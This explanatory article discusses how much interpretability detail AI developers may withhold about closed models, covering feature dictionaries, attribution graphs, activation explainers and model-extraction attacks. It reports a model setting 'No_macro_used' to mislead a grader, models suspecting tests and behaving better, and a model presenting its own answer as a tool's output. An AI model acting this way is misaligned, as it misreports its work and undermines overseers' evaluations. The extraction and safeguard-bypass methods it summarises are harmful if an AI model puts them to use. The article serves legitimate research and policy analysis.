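# When may AI developers withhold interpretability details about proprietary models?

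## What does looking inside a closed model produce, and what do developers leave out?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Researchers try to find out which concepts a model represents internally, which of those concepts led to a given answer, and whether the reasons a model writes down match the processing that took place. The companies that build the most capable language models mostly keep them proprietary, or "closed", so outside researchers can send text in and read what comes back, but only the developer can look inside.

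Developers study the internals of their closed models and publish much of what they find. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also used such findings in the audits it runs before releasing a model. But the publications leave out part of the evidence. A paper may report that a model contains an internal signal for some concept and show the texts that set it off, but omit the numbers another laboratory would need to find the signal. How much a developer may fairly withhold depends on what the omitted items are and what harm releasing them would cause. Answering both questions requires some knowledge of what the research produces.

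### Weights, activations and features

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which alters them. It then produces a probability for every possible next token. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer alters the lists. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are the lists partway through the calculation for a particular text. Anyone who has the weights can compute the activations for any text. Users of a closed model can see neither, which researchers call black-box access. White-box access includes both.

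If a user's sentence mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, the activations must carry some trace of it, since the model can go on to discuss San Francisco. But no entry in the list is labelled "bridge", and single artificial neurons are poor guides because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they cannot have a separate neuron for each. Researchers therefore look for features, which are fixed combinations of many entries, called directions, that tend to be active when a recognisable concept is present.

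Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to break activations into many features, few of them active at once. Call the list of activations for one token x. The autoencoder gives every candidate feature i a score, fᵢ(x), by multiplying x with a set of learned numbers, adding a constant, and replacing any negative result with zero. It then tries to rebuild x from the scores alone:

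x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Here b is a constant list, F is the number of features, and each dᵢ is a list as long as x. Training adjusts the learned numbers so as to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original. The sum grows with every feature in use, which pushes most scores to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up for that sparseness. The result is a dictionary of F feature vectors, a small number of which roughly describe any one token. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about one million, four million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the rebuilt lists accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

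The autoencoder isn't told which concepts to look for, so researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. Feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The texts that activated it most strongly were essentially all references to the bridge, while similar bridges and other tourist attractions activated it more weakly. For this and three other features, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well roughly a thousand examples each matched the feature's label, on a four-point scale from "completely irrelevant" to a clean match. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value while Sonnet was writing, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

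A feature that is active only when the bridge comes up may still be inactive on many texts that mention it, and the researchers acknowledge that they had more difficulty measuring this rigorously. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the feature responded strongly each time. Missed mentions hardly matter for a landmark, but they matter more for the features related to deception and power-seeking in the same dictionaries, because a monitor that rarely raises false alarms could still miss the behavior it is meant to detect. The researchers also warn against reading much into the mere existence of such features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

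### Probes, attribution graphs and written explanations

White-box research also produces probes, which are simpler than dictionaries. The researcher collects texts that mention the bridge and texts that do not, records the activations for each, and trains a basic classifier to tell the two groups apart. The resulting probe gives a single score for a single property. Unlike an autoencoder, a probe requires the researcher to name the property in advance, and Lindsey and colleagues expect that coming up with the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step as models grow more complicated.

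An attribution graph maps which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues examined a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could answer by first identifying the state as Texas, or it could have memorised the answer. They found that features for Dallas fed features for Texas, which in turn favoured "Austin", alongside a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

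Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing* how they build such a graph. They train a substitute for part of the model, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units are features of the kind a dictionary contains. They run the prompt and record every active feature as a node. The strength of the link from one feature to another is the source feature's activity multiplied by the weight connecting them. Whatever the substitute fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Because the full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, they prune it, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. A person then groups and names the remaining nodes, and the team tests the resulting explanation by intervening on the original model.

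So a graph goes through several rounds of human choices before a reader sees it. The method itself also leaves something out, because it shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these tools, which explains a model's activations in English. The method trains two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, learns to turn an activation into a paragraph, and the other learns to turn the paragraph back into the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the theory that a paragraph must capture what an activation encodes if the activation can be recovered from it. For a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, the paragraph would ideally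 describe a San Francisco landmark. The paragraphs can also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, the explanation named a specific chronicle that the text never mentions.

### What a full account of one finding would contain

For example, to check the claim that Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and that the feature affects what the model writes, another laboratory that had the model would also need the following.

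- The layer. Templeton and colleagues took activations from the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. At another depth the bridge might show up differently or not at all.
- The dictionary and its size. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Size also governs what an absence means: Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them among 34 million. A developer's statement that it found no feature for some dangerous concept is therefore hard to weigh without knowing how big the dictionary was.
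- The feature vectors, that is, the numbers dᵢ for the bridge and the numbers that compute its score. With these a checker can measure the feature on new texts and repeat the tampering. Without them the checker has to train a new dictionary and hope that it contains something similar.
- The prompts tried, in their exact wording, along with any hidden instructions to the model and the strength of each intervention. Ten times the normal maximum is a hard push, and one would want to know what happened at two.
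- How the authors chose the examples. Templeton and colleagues picked their four opening features because these had straightforward interpretations, and they tell readers not to take them as representative.
- The failures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" by editing an explanation, and it worked roughly half of the time. A reader who saw one success would think the method better than it is.
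- The code and its settings. Ameisen and colleagues call their pruning thresholds arbitrary, and for one prompt a looser or tighter threshold leaves anything from 236 nodes to 27.

The items differ in who can use them. A layer number or a feature vector is of little practical use to someone with only black-box access, who has no activations to apply it to. But any careful reader, even one with no access to the model, can use an account of failures and of how the researchers chose their examples to judge how much a finding proves. The risks of releasing these two kinds of detail also differ.

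### What developers have released since 2024

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic published the training method, the three dictionary sizes, many statistics, and a browser in which readers could look up features and the texts that activate them. It did not release the dictionaries' vectors. A month later, in June 2024, OpenAI described an autoencoder with 16 million features for its closed model GPT-4, and released code and trained autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an old model whose weights were already public. Google has gone further for its open Gemma models by releasing a collection of dictionaries named Gemma Scope. Developers have continued to report on closed models and release tools for open ones. The table compares the later Anthropic cases with the Sonnet one.

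| Case | What Anthropic published | What it held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, May 2024 | Method, dictionary sizes, position of the layer ("middle"), text examples for features | Size of the model, units on certain plots, the real tokenizer, the feature vectors | "a proprietary model for both safety and competitive reasons", in the words of Templeton and colleagues, covering the first three items |
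| Claude 3.5 Haiku attribution graphs, March 2025 | Interactive graphs, feature displays, training guidance, pruning method, code for the interface | Numbered layers for Haiku's features, the trained transcoder | None beside the layer labels or the list of shared materials |
| Claude Mythos Preview audit, system card of April 2026 | A training transcript with written explanations of the model's activations, which the May 2026 paper reprints | The autoencoder that produced the explanations | None in Anthropic's announcement of the method |
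| Natural language autoencoders, May 2026 | Training code, trained autoencoders for open models, an online demonstration, layer given as two-thirds of the way through | The autoencoders for Claude models, one system prompt | None in the announcement, and none where the authors note the redacted prompt |

The Sonnet paper has the fullest explanation, though it is short. Templeton and colleagues give two reasons for a list of three omissions that begins with "such as", and refer readers to a general statement of Anthropic's views on safety. They don't say which reason applies to which omission, so a reader cannot tell whether they removed the units from a plot to protect the public or to protect a commercial lead. Those two purposes would justify different omissions. The same paper is clearer about a much smaller omission. When the team forced a code-error feature to a high value, the model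 made up an error message that contained a real person's name. They redacted the name and told readers what they had removed. Readers don't need the name to assess the experiment, and the redaction raises no suspicion.

The Haiku papers report their methods' failures as well as their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their case studies "undoubtedly a biased sample". They found the features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they investigated. They also say that a safety audit that used the method and found no problem would be only modest evidence that none existed, since there is a significant chance that the method would have missed it. Ameisen and colleagues also disclose reconstruction errors, the volume of training text (about 16 billion tokens for the largest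 Haiku transcoder) and pseudocode for pruning the graphs.

The published locations of Haiku's features are less precise. For an 18-layer research model, the same team shows sample features from layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, but it groups Haiku's samples only under "first layer", "mid-layer" and "final layer". The graphs of Haiku also drop the usual vertical arrangement by layer. Lindsey and colleagues disclose this and explain that a node's height now depends on the longest path linking it to the input, but they do not connect the change with secrecy. They may have made it for legibility. Either way, an outsider could not tell at what depth Haiku represents Texas.

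By 2026, interpretability findings had moved from the research blog into the evidence for releasing a model, so more depends on them. In the Mythos Preview example, the model was told not to use macros (shortcuts that stand in for longer code). It used one anyway and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the written explanations of its activations described a trick to mislead the grader, which the model's visible output did not mention. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, also reports that Claude's activations suggested it suspected a test on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of conversations from users who had opted in to training. If the figures are right, some safety tests measure models that suspect they are being tested and behave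 better as a result.

The team has given readers several ways to judge the results. They published the instructions for the automatic grader that decides whether an explanation shows awareness of a test, and two of them graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. That agreement supports the grader's reading of the explanations but not the accuracy of the explanations themselves, which make false claims about the text the model is reading at what the team calls a substantial rate. The team also cannot check claims about the model's suspicions against any observable truth, so they test whether the measure moves as it should, for instance whether more realistic scenarios lower it. They do, which is decent evidence for the trend and weaker evidence for any exact percentage.

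The team's rule is to trust a theme when it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens and to be wary of single details. Readers can apply this rule only where the team has chosen to show the neighbouring explanations. The online demonstration on Neuronpedia (2026), a public site for exploring the insides of models, lets anyone try the method on open models, and the code lets them train their own version. But Anthropic has not released the Claude autoencoders, and its announcement mentions the release for open models twice without explaining why it is limited to them. The choice of model may affect the results. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the same kind of autoencoder on three families of open models and saw unsupported details increase with training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a roughly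 flat rate of false claims for Claude. The method is also still changing, so a percentage measured with one version may not hold for the next. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, find that prolonged training can hurt performance on some auditing tasks, and they offer extensions that reduce the false claims.

Developers can also describe a detail without publishing it, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with a system prompt. In one experiment, they rigged a calculator, and Claude Opus 4.6 ignored its output and reported its own, correct answer as though the calculator had produced it. They left the system prompt out of the paper but explained that it told the model that users could not see the tool's output, for security reasons, and that it should report results accurately. Readers can follow the argument from this description but can't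 repeat the test, because small changes of wording can alter what a model does.

Anthropic's claims have grown more ambitious. A July 2026 entry in *Transformer Circuits Thread*, RSS Parrot's feed of titles and summaries from the company's interpretability papers, covers *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee and colleagues. They report that Claude maintains a small, privileged set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. If so, this affects how far anyone should believe a model's statements about itself. Customers with only black-box access could not settle that question, because they can collect what Claude says about its own processing but have no activations to compare it with.

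### The reasons to be tested

In these cases, developers have given a general reason for withholding details only once, and it combined safety and competition without separating them. The omissions they did not explain may still be defensible. Published details might let an outsider work out a closed model's architecture, recover some of its weights, or extract private data. They might also help rivals build stronger models. Someone who knows which feature governs refusals might try to switch it off, and Templeton and colleagues found that manipulating features could get around a model's safeguards. A company may also claim commercial secrecy, on the ground that the information is valuable because competitors lack it, or it may point to expense. Anthropic describes its natural language autoencoders as expensive to train and run, but it presents this as a limitation of the method and has not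 used it to explain why the Claude versions remain private.

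## Could published details reveal a model's architecture, its weights or private data?

Publishing interpretability findings could reveal a closed model's architecture (the number and size of its layers), some of its weights, or text that it was trained on or processed for a customer. How serious the leak would be depends on what the developer publishes and whether outsiders could have found the same information another way.

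### How much of the model each item contains

The table lists what a developer might publish, starting with the item that contains least of the model.

| Item | What an outsider learns about the model | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prose finding ("it identifies Texas before it answers Austin") | One fact about its processing | Every number |
| Feature labels | Which concepts the researchers found | Every number in the feature vectors |
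| Relative layer depth ("two-thirds of the way through") | Roughly where a concept appears | The number of layers |
| Attribution graph for one prompt | Strengths of links on that prompt; a minimum depth, if the nodes carry layer numbers | The vectors behind the nodes |
| Feature vectors | The model's width; one direction per feature | The rules that produce activations |
| Activations on chosen texts | The width; exact results of the model's calculation on those texts | The weights, though a very large supply would allow imitation of whole layers |
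| Full dictionary | The width; a map of the concepts found at one layer | The rules that lead into and out of that layer |
| Full replacement model | Width and depth; an imitation of part of every layer; the real weights of the rest | The real weights of the imitated part |

Some details reveal a model's architecture only when combined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues place the layer they studied two-thirds of the way through the model. If they had also called it layer 20, readers could have worked out that the model has 30 layers. Someone who knows the depth and the width (the number of entries in each list of activations) can estimate the number of weights, which for a conventional language model is roughly 12 × layers × width². For example, 32 layers and a width of 4,096 give about 6.4 billion weights. This formula fails for mixture-of-experts models, which contain several alternative sub-networks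 and use only some of them for each token.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet shows how much the items differ. Templeton and colleagues published the feature's label, its identification number and some texts that activate it, and none of these contains any of the model's numbers. Suppose they had also published the feature vector. A reader could count its entries and would know Sonnet's width. Anthropic has not disclosed the width, but assume that it is 4,096, a size that several open models use. One vector would then hold 4,096 numbers. The largest dictionary has exactly 33,554,432 features, so its feature vectors would hold

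33,554,432 × 4,096 ≈ 137 billion numbers.

The numbers used to compute each feature's score would fill a second table of the same size, bringing the total to about 275 billion numbers. The complete list of labels would include none of these numbers.

However, the file's size is a poor guide to how much of the model it contains. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) point out in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that most known language models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion weights. On these assumptions, the dictionary would contain about 40 times as many numbers as the model. Many of those numbers would also be useless, since Templeton and colleagues found that about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

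No one could run the model from the dictionary either, because it describes the activations at one layer but not the calculations that produce them. Turning a new sentence into those activations requires the first half of Sonnet, and predicting the next word from them requires the second half. A determined attacker might get useful hints from a dictionary about which directions the neighbouring layers read and write, but those hints would fall far short of working weights.

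### Why a replacement model is closer to a copy

Circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs, uses a tool that imitates the model's computations. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda define a transcoder as a wider and sparser approximation of an MLP. It is trained to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct its own input. The cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained has as many layers as the model it imitates, and their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Anyone who obtained that transcoder would learn Haiku's depth and width.

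The transcoder cannot generate text by itself because it has no attention layers. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains how researchers combine a transcoder with the original model. The full replacement model uses the transcoder's reconstructions in place of every MLP's output and keeps the original attention layers unchanged. A developer that released a working full replacement model would therefore release a partial copy of the original, made up of some of its real weights and an imitation of the others.

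A replacement model would be an imperfect copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues report that the best replacement for their 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They tested it only on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement may well be higher on ordinary text, which has many predictable words. Errors also accumulate from one layer to the next. Their local replacement model matches the original's output exactly, but only by adding back the errors measured on one particular prompt, and those corrections don't work on other prompts.

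The imitation may also compute its answers differently from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a small artificial model whose true computation the researchers knew, the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour. This would hinder someone who hoped to recover the original weights from the transcoder, but it would matter much less to someone who only wanted a model that gives the same answers.

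Publishing activations in large quantities could have the same result. Ameisen and colleagues stored activations from every layer, for billions of tokens, to train a cross-layer transcoder. A rival with that store could train a transcoder too. A paper needs only a tiny fraction of these activations to support a single claim. One layer's activations for 100 prompts of 50 tokens each would be about 20 million numbers at the assumed width, and would not show how the other layers work. So a developer who withholds activations because of leakage should say how many activations are at issue, and from how many layers.

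### What outsiders could already extract from ordinary outputs

Paying customers could discover the width of some closed models through the API (application programming interface), without interpretability research. An API lets a customer's software send text to a hosted model and receive the reply. Some APIs also returned the model's scores for a few of the most likely next tokens.

These scores reveal the width because of the shape of the model's last layer. This layer takes the final activations, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and turns them into one score for each token in the vocabulary, of which there may be 100,000. If W is the table of weights in that layer, H holds the final activations for a set of prompts, and Q holds the resulting scores, then

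Q = W · H.

Each set of scores has 100,000 entries but depends on only 4,096 underlying numbers. Once an outsider has collected 4,096 independent sets, every further set is a weighted sum of those. The outsider can therefore find the model's width by counting the independent sets.

Two teams reached this idea independently and published it in March 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested it on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

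| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers published three of them because OpenAI had retired those models, and withheld the other two at the company's request. They recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage, then deleted the data. The recovered weights were off by less than 0.001 on average, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in the team's tests on open models.

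Finlayson and colleagues examined a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000, collecting nearly 6,000 sets of scores. The number of independent sets leveled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the count. This result is weaker than that of Carlini and colleagues because nobody at OpenAI confirmed it.

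The teams also differ over what an attacker gains. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the width does not let a competitor fully recover the last layer or improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues did recover that layer, but only up to a certain kind of linear transformation. The attacker sees the layer's outputs but not its inputs, so every version of the layer that differs from the real one by such a transformation fits the evidence equally well. Carlini and colleagues prove that no attack of this kind can remove the ambiguity. They saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second one. At a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the last layer would hold about 410 million weights, or about 6% of a model with 7 billion.

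A developer could remove this ambiguity by publishing the final activations for several thousand prompts. If outsiders could also obtain the complete scores for the same prompts, they would know both Q and H and could solve for W itself with ordinary algebra. Activations from the middle of a model, which Templeton and colleagues studied, would not let them solve for W in this way.

Large enough tables of interpretability results could also reveal the model's width. The strength of a direct link between two features comes from the dot product of two vectors whose length is the width. A table of such links between 5,000 features at one layer and 5,000 at a later one could therefore have no more linearly independent rows than the width, and a reader could count them. An attribution graph for a single prompt is far too small for this, because only about a hundred features are active at each token.

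After Carlini and colleagues told them of the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues would have preferred the APIs unchanged, because customers could use the same information to check which model they were paying for and to notice when a provider had quietly changed it. Their argument depends on the model's width being worth little to a rival, and OpenAI evidently disagreed, at least about models still on sale.

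### What has changed since 2024

Later research has added more to the theory of extraction than to the list of stolen weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey covering 25 classes of attack on hosted models, still uses the 2024 recovery of OpenAI's last layers as its example of exact extraction. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) notes that researchers have also stolen hidden prompts and the decoding algorithm, the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities. These are useful to know about a product, but they aren't enough to rebuild a model.

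Mathematicians have proved that an attacker can copy certain language models efficiently if the API returns a probability for every possible next token. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) points out that production APIs usually return only the top five or 20 probabilities. This limits how exactly an attacker can reproduce the model's probabilities, but it may limit the copying of its skills less, so the paper evaluates the two separately.

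Copying a model's skills is also the easier attack. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes attackers who ask a model a broad set of questions and use the answers to reproduce its abilities elsewhere. They need neither the width nor any feature vectors, so withholding interpretability details does not stop them. Providers can instead monitor requests for signs of extraction. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each of an attacker's queries may look harmless, while a suspicious pattern builds up over many requests.

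OpenAI could alter its API within weeks to defend against an attack, but nobody can withdraw a dictionary that other people have downloaded, and researchers may later find an unforeseen use for it. This is a reason for caution about releasing large sets of numbers from a current model. It applies only weakly to labels, layer fractions and written findings, which contain little that a future attack could use.

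### Can anyone read a text from its activations?

Activations can reveal the text a model was given, even though they look like meaningless lists of numbers. Engineers have sometimes assumed that they can't. For example, a phone might run the first few layers of a model and send only the activations to a server, on the assumption that the user's words stay on the phone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains why this is unsafe. An earlier proof showed that two different texts never produce the same sequence of last-layer activations, so someone with enough computing power could in principle recover the exact text from them.

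The recovery method in that paper needs the model's weights, its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers. A reader of an interpretability paper about Claude has none of these. Much of the related work also assumes that the attacker has the weights. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025), which reconstructs hidden prompts from a model's outputs, justifies this assumption partly by arguing that groups who split a model across several machines mostly use open models, because sharing a proprietary one this way would reveal its weights to everyone taking part.

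Secret weights are only a partial defence, though. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) presents four attacks that recover prompts from a model's internal activations, covering attackers with and without the weights. The attacks could recover prompts even from activations deep in the model. When the researchers added enough random noise to the activations to make the model significantly less useful, they could still recover text close in meaning to the original.

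Partial information about a model's output can be enough to reconstruct its input. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) used such information to recover 139 tokens of personal information from made-up conversations between users and a chatbot. They had the models' weights, and the models had at most 3 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. But they found that the length of the input and the size of the vocabulary affected the difficulty more than the size of the model, so being large doesn't necessarily make a model safe.

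An attacker may also want only one fact about a text, such as whether it concerns an illness. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could predict attributes of the input, including ones the user had not asked about, from the model's top 20 output scores. The classifiers did better than chance with as few as 100 examples, and internal activations generally contained more of this information than the scores. If a developer released activations together with their texts for public documents, and activations without texts for customers' conversations, readers could train a classifier on the first set and apply it to the second.

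These privacy concerns apply to activations for particular texts. If the text is already public, or the researchers wrote it themselves, its activations reveal nothing private. A developer can show how the bridge feature behaves on a Wikipedia article without exposing anyone's private data. Activations from customers' conversations need much more care, because once published they stay public for good, and the weights might leak later. Outside evaluators who need to see them can work under controls like those described in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025).

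### Private and copyrighted text in feature examples

Feature labels contain none of the model's weights, but researchers usually justify a label by showing the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues chose theirs from the top 20 texts for each feature in the data they used to train the dictionary. The published snippets include lines from online forums that appear to contain the writers' usernames, which anyone can read without attacking the model.

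If about 35% of the features in the largest dictionary are ever active, and a developer published 20 texts for each of those, readers would have up to 235 million snippets, though some would repeat. Nobody could check so many by hand. Each feature also collects texts that have something in common, which adds to the problem. A feature that responds to home addresses would gather addresses from all over the data in one place.

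The risk of disclosure also depends on the data researchers use. Ameisen and colleagues trained the transcoders for their 18-layer research model only on pretraining data, the general text a model first learns from. For Haiku they added fine-tuning data, the more selective text that shapes a finished product's behaviour. A developer has better reason to keep fine-tuning data private, and it may include text that people did not expect anyone to publish.

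Copyright raises a separate problem. A short extract that illustrates a scientific point is usually easier to defend than a long one, though the law varies by country. Extracts may also reveal which works the developer used. If a feature's top examples included a paragraph from a recent novel, the novelist would learn that the book was in the data and might sue. A developer might withhold examples for such legal and commercial reasons, and it would then be misleading to say that it did so to protect the model.

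Customers can sometimes extract training text from a model by prompting it. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) proposes ways to measure that risk for APIs that return at most 20 token probabilities, and counts an extraction as successful when the model generates a protected passage. An attacker has to find a prompt that works, whereas anyone browsing published features sees the training text immediately.

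Developers can avoid most of this without hiding the finding by running the features over a public collection of text and showing the top examples from there. Ameisen and colleagues did something similar when they evaluated their graphs on short sequences from the Pile, an open dataset, with its books removed. However, a feature that responds to something rare in public text may then look empty or misleading. A developer that makes this switch should say so and report whether the feature behaves differently on the original data. Where the original example matters, the developer can remove the name and mark the gap, as Templeton and colleagues did with the name in a made-up error message.

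### Which items carry a real risk

A developer can reasonably refuse to publish a working replacement model, enough activations from many layers to train one, or final-layer activations when outsiders can also obtain the complete scores, because each poses a serious risk to the model. The same is true of the transcoder without its attention layers, because it imitates part of every layer and also reveals the architecture.

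Publishing a full dictionary for one layer is a less clear case. It reveals the layer's width and a detailed map of the layer, and it cannot be undone, but no research described above recovers weights from a dictionary. A company that withholds one because of leakage is guarding against a possible future attack. There may be stronger reasons to withhold it, such as the risk that people would use it to defeat a model's safeguards.

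Single feature vectors reveal little beyond the model's width. Customers could find that out for $800 or less in 2024, and OpenAI later allowed researchers to publish it for retired models. Exact layer numbers likewise reveal little beyond the depth. A developer might still want to keep such facts from competitors as trade secrets, but that has little to do with the security of the weights. This reason for secrecy also weakens with time, and may no longer apply once the developer has withdrawn the model from sale.

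The risk of leakage doesn't justify withholding written findings, labels, relative depths, dictionary size, graph-pruning settings, the number of failed attempts, or a few mid-layer activations on public text. The danger in publishing example texts is to the people who wrote them or are named in them, and a developer can address it by choosing different examples.

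## Could the details help rivals build stronger models, or help people misuse this one?

A published finding can do harm even if it reveals nothing about a model's size, weights or training data. Rivals might use it to improve their own models. Safety researchers call this a capability externality, meaning that safety research unintentionally helps make models more powerful. Other people might use the finding to get past the model's safeguards. The two risks involve different details, because rivals want ideas that work on other models, while people trying to misuse this model want facts about it in particular.

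### The argument for closing some of the research

Interpretability researchers argued in 2023 about whether they should publish their work at all. Engineers who understand how a network works are better placed to improve it. Interpretability had done little by then to make models stronger or safer, but a tool good enough to make them safe could probably make them stronger too.

One proposal was to decide case by case. Researchers would weigh how much a result helps people align AI systems (make them do what humans intend) against how much it helps people make the systems more powerful. They would publish most work widely, but first show work that could make systems much more powerful to a few trusted people and organisations. Supporters admitted that the comparison is often hard to make in advance. They also expected a handful of publications to do most of the good or harm, so nobody could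 infer from five harmless papers that a sixth, more important one would be harmless.

Others wanted researchers to prepare to keep some interpretability work secret. They expected the field to produce serious capability gains before it could make advanced AI safe, though they doubted it was yet close to insights that would speed up AI progress. They accepted that secrecy slows research, and they thought open work on capabilities was a much bigger problem. They preferred a network of researchers at different organisations who would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

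A developer that keeps a finding to itself makes no such promise. Its own engineers, whose job is to build stronger models, can still use the finding, while rivals and outside safety researchers cannot. If the finding speeds up progress, the developer gets the whole benefit. A company that cites capability externalities as its reason for secrecy should therefore be able to show that its training teams don't use the finding either. Otherwise it is protecting a competitive lead, which may be legitimate but needs a different justification.

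Critics of withholding details also argued that it slows the improvement of interpretability software, which gets better when thousands of people use it, report problems and fix them. Far more people work on making models stronger than on understanding them, so an open paper on interpretability probably helps the smaller field more, relative to its size. But the larger field also has more people ready to exploit anything useful. Neither side had much data, and both kept returning to one example.

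### H3 and Hyena

Most language models use attention, which compares each token with every earlier token. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this computation. H3, an architecture that researchers described in December 2022, replaces attention with state space models, so the computation grows only a little faster than the length of the text. The difficulty was getting such a model to recall something from much earlier in the text.

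*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, traces part of the solution to Anthropic's work on induction heads. An induction head is an attention component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it then. If "Gate" followed "Golden" earlier in a text, the head will favour "Gate" when "Golden" appears again. *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, the paper that introduced H3, sketches a two-layer attention model that could solve a recall task and credits Anthropic's construction as the inspiration. *Hyena Hierarchy*, which introduced a successor to H3, likewise thanks "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers".

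The post's writer doubted that either architecture would become the standard, but took them as proof that the mechanism was real. One commenter replied that other authors had credited interpretability with capability advances before, and that as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or kept working as models grew. Another commenter thought this reassurance unfair, arguing that interpretability had led to just as few improvements in alignment and that more papers had used it to pursue capabilities.

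An acknowledgement is weak evidence of cause, because researchers also thank work they could have managed without. H3 also drew on other research. Its name comes from earlier papers on HiPPO, the method that started this line of state space models. But the commenters judged the architecture too early. Companies have since released models that mix state space layers with attention, such as AI21's Jamba, although we can't tell from this how much induction heads influenced them.

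However much interpretability research contributed to H3, the contribution was a general account of how a small attention model can recall information. Designing H3 did not require the feature vectors, layer numbers or weights of any commercial model, so Anthropic could have withheld all such details about Claude without hindering the work.

### What rivals have gained since 2025

Recent surveys suggest that researchers are putting interpretability to more practical use, but that it has improved capabilities only modestly so far. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a shift from explaining models to editing, steering and designing them, and notes that models designed to be interpretable typically perform worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of models that work through problems at length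 before answering, reports that people already use findings about internal structure to improve a model's performance while it is running, but lists using them in training as a future direction.

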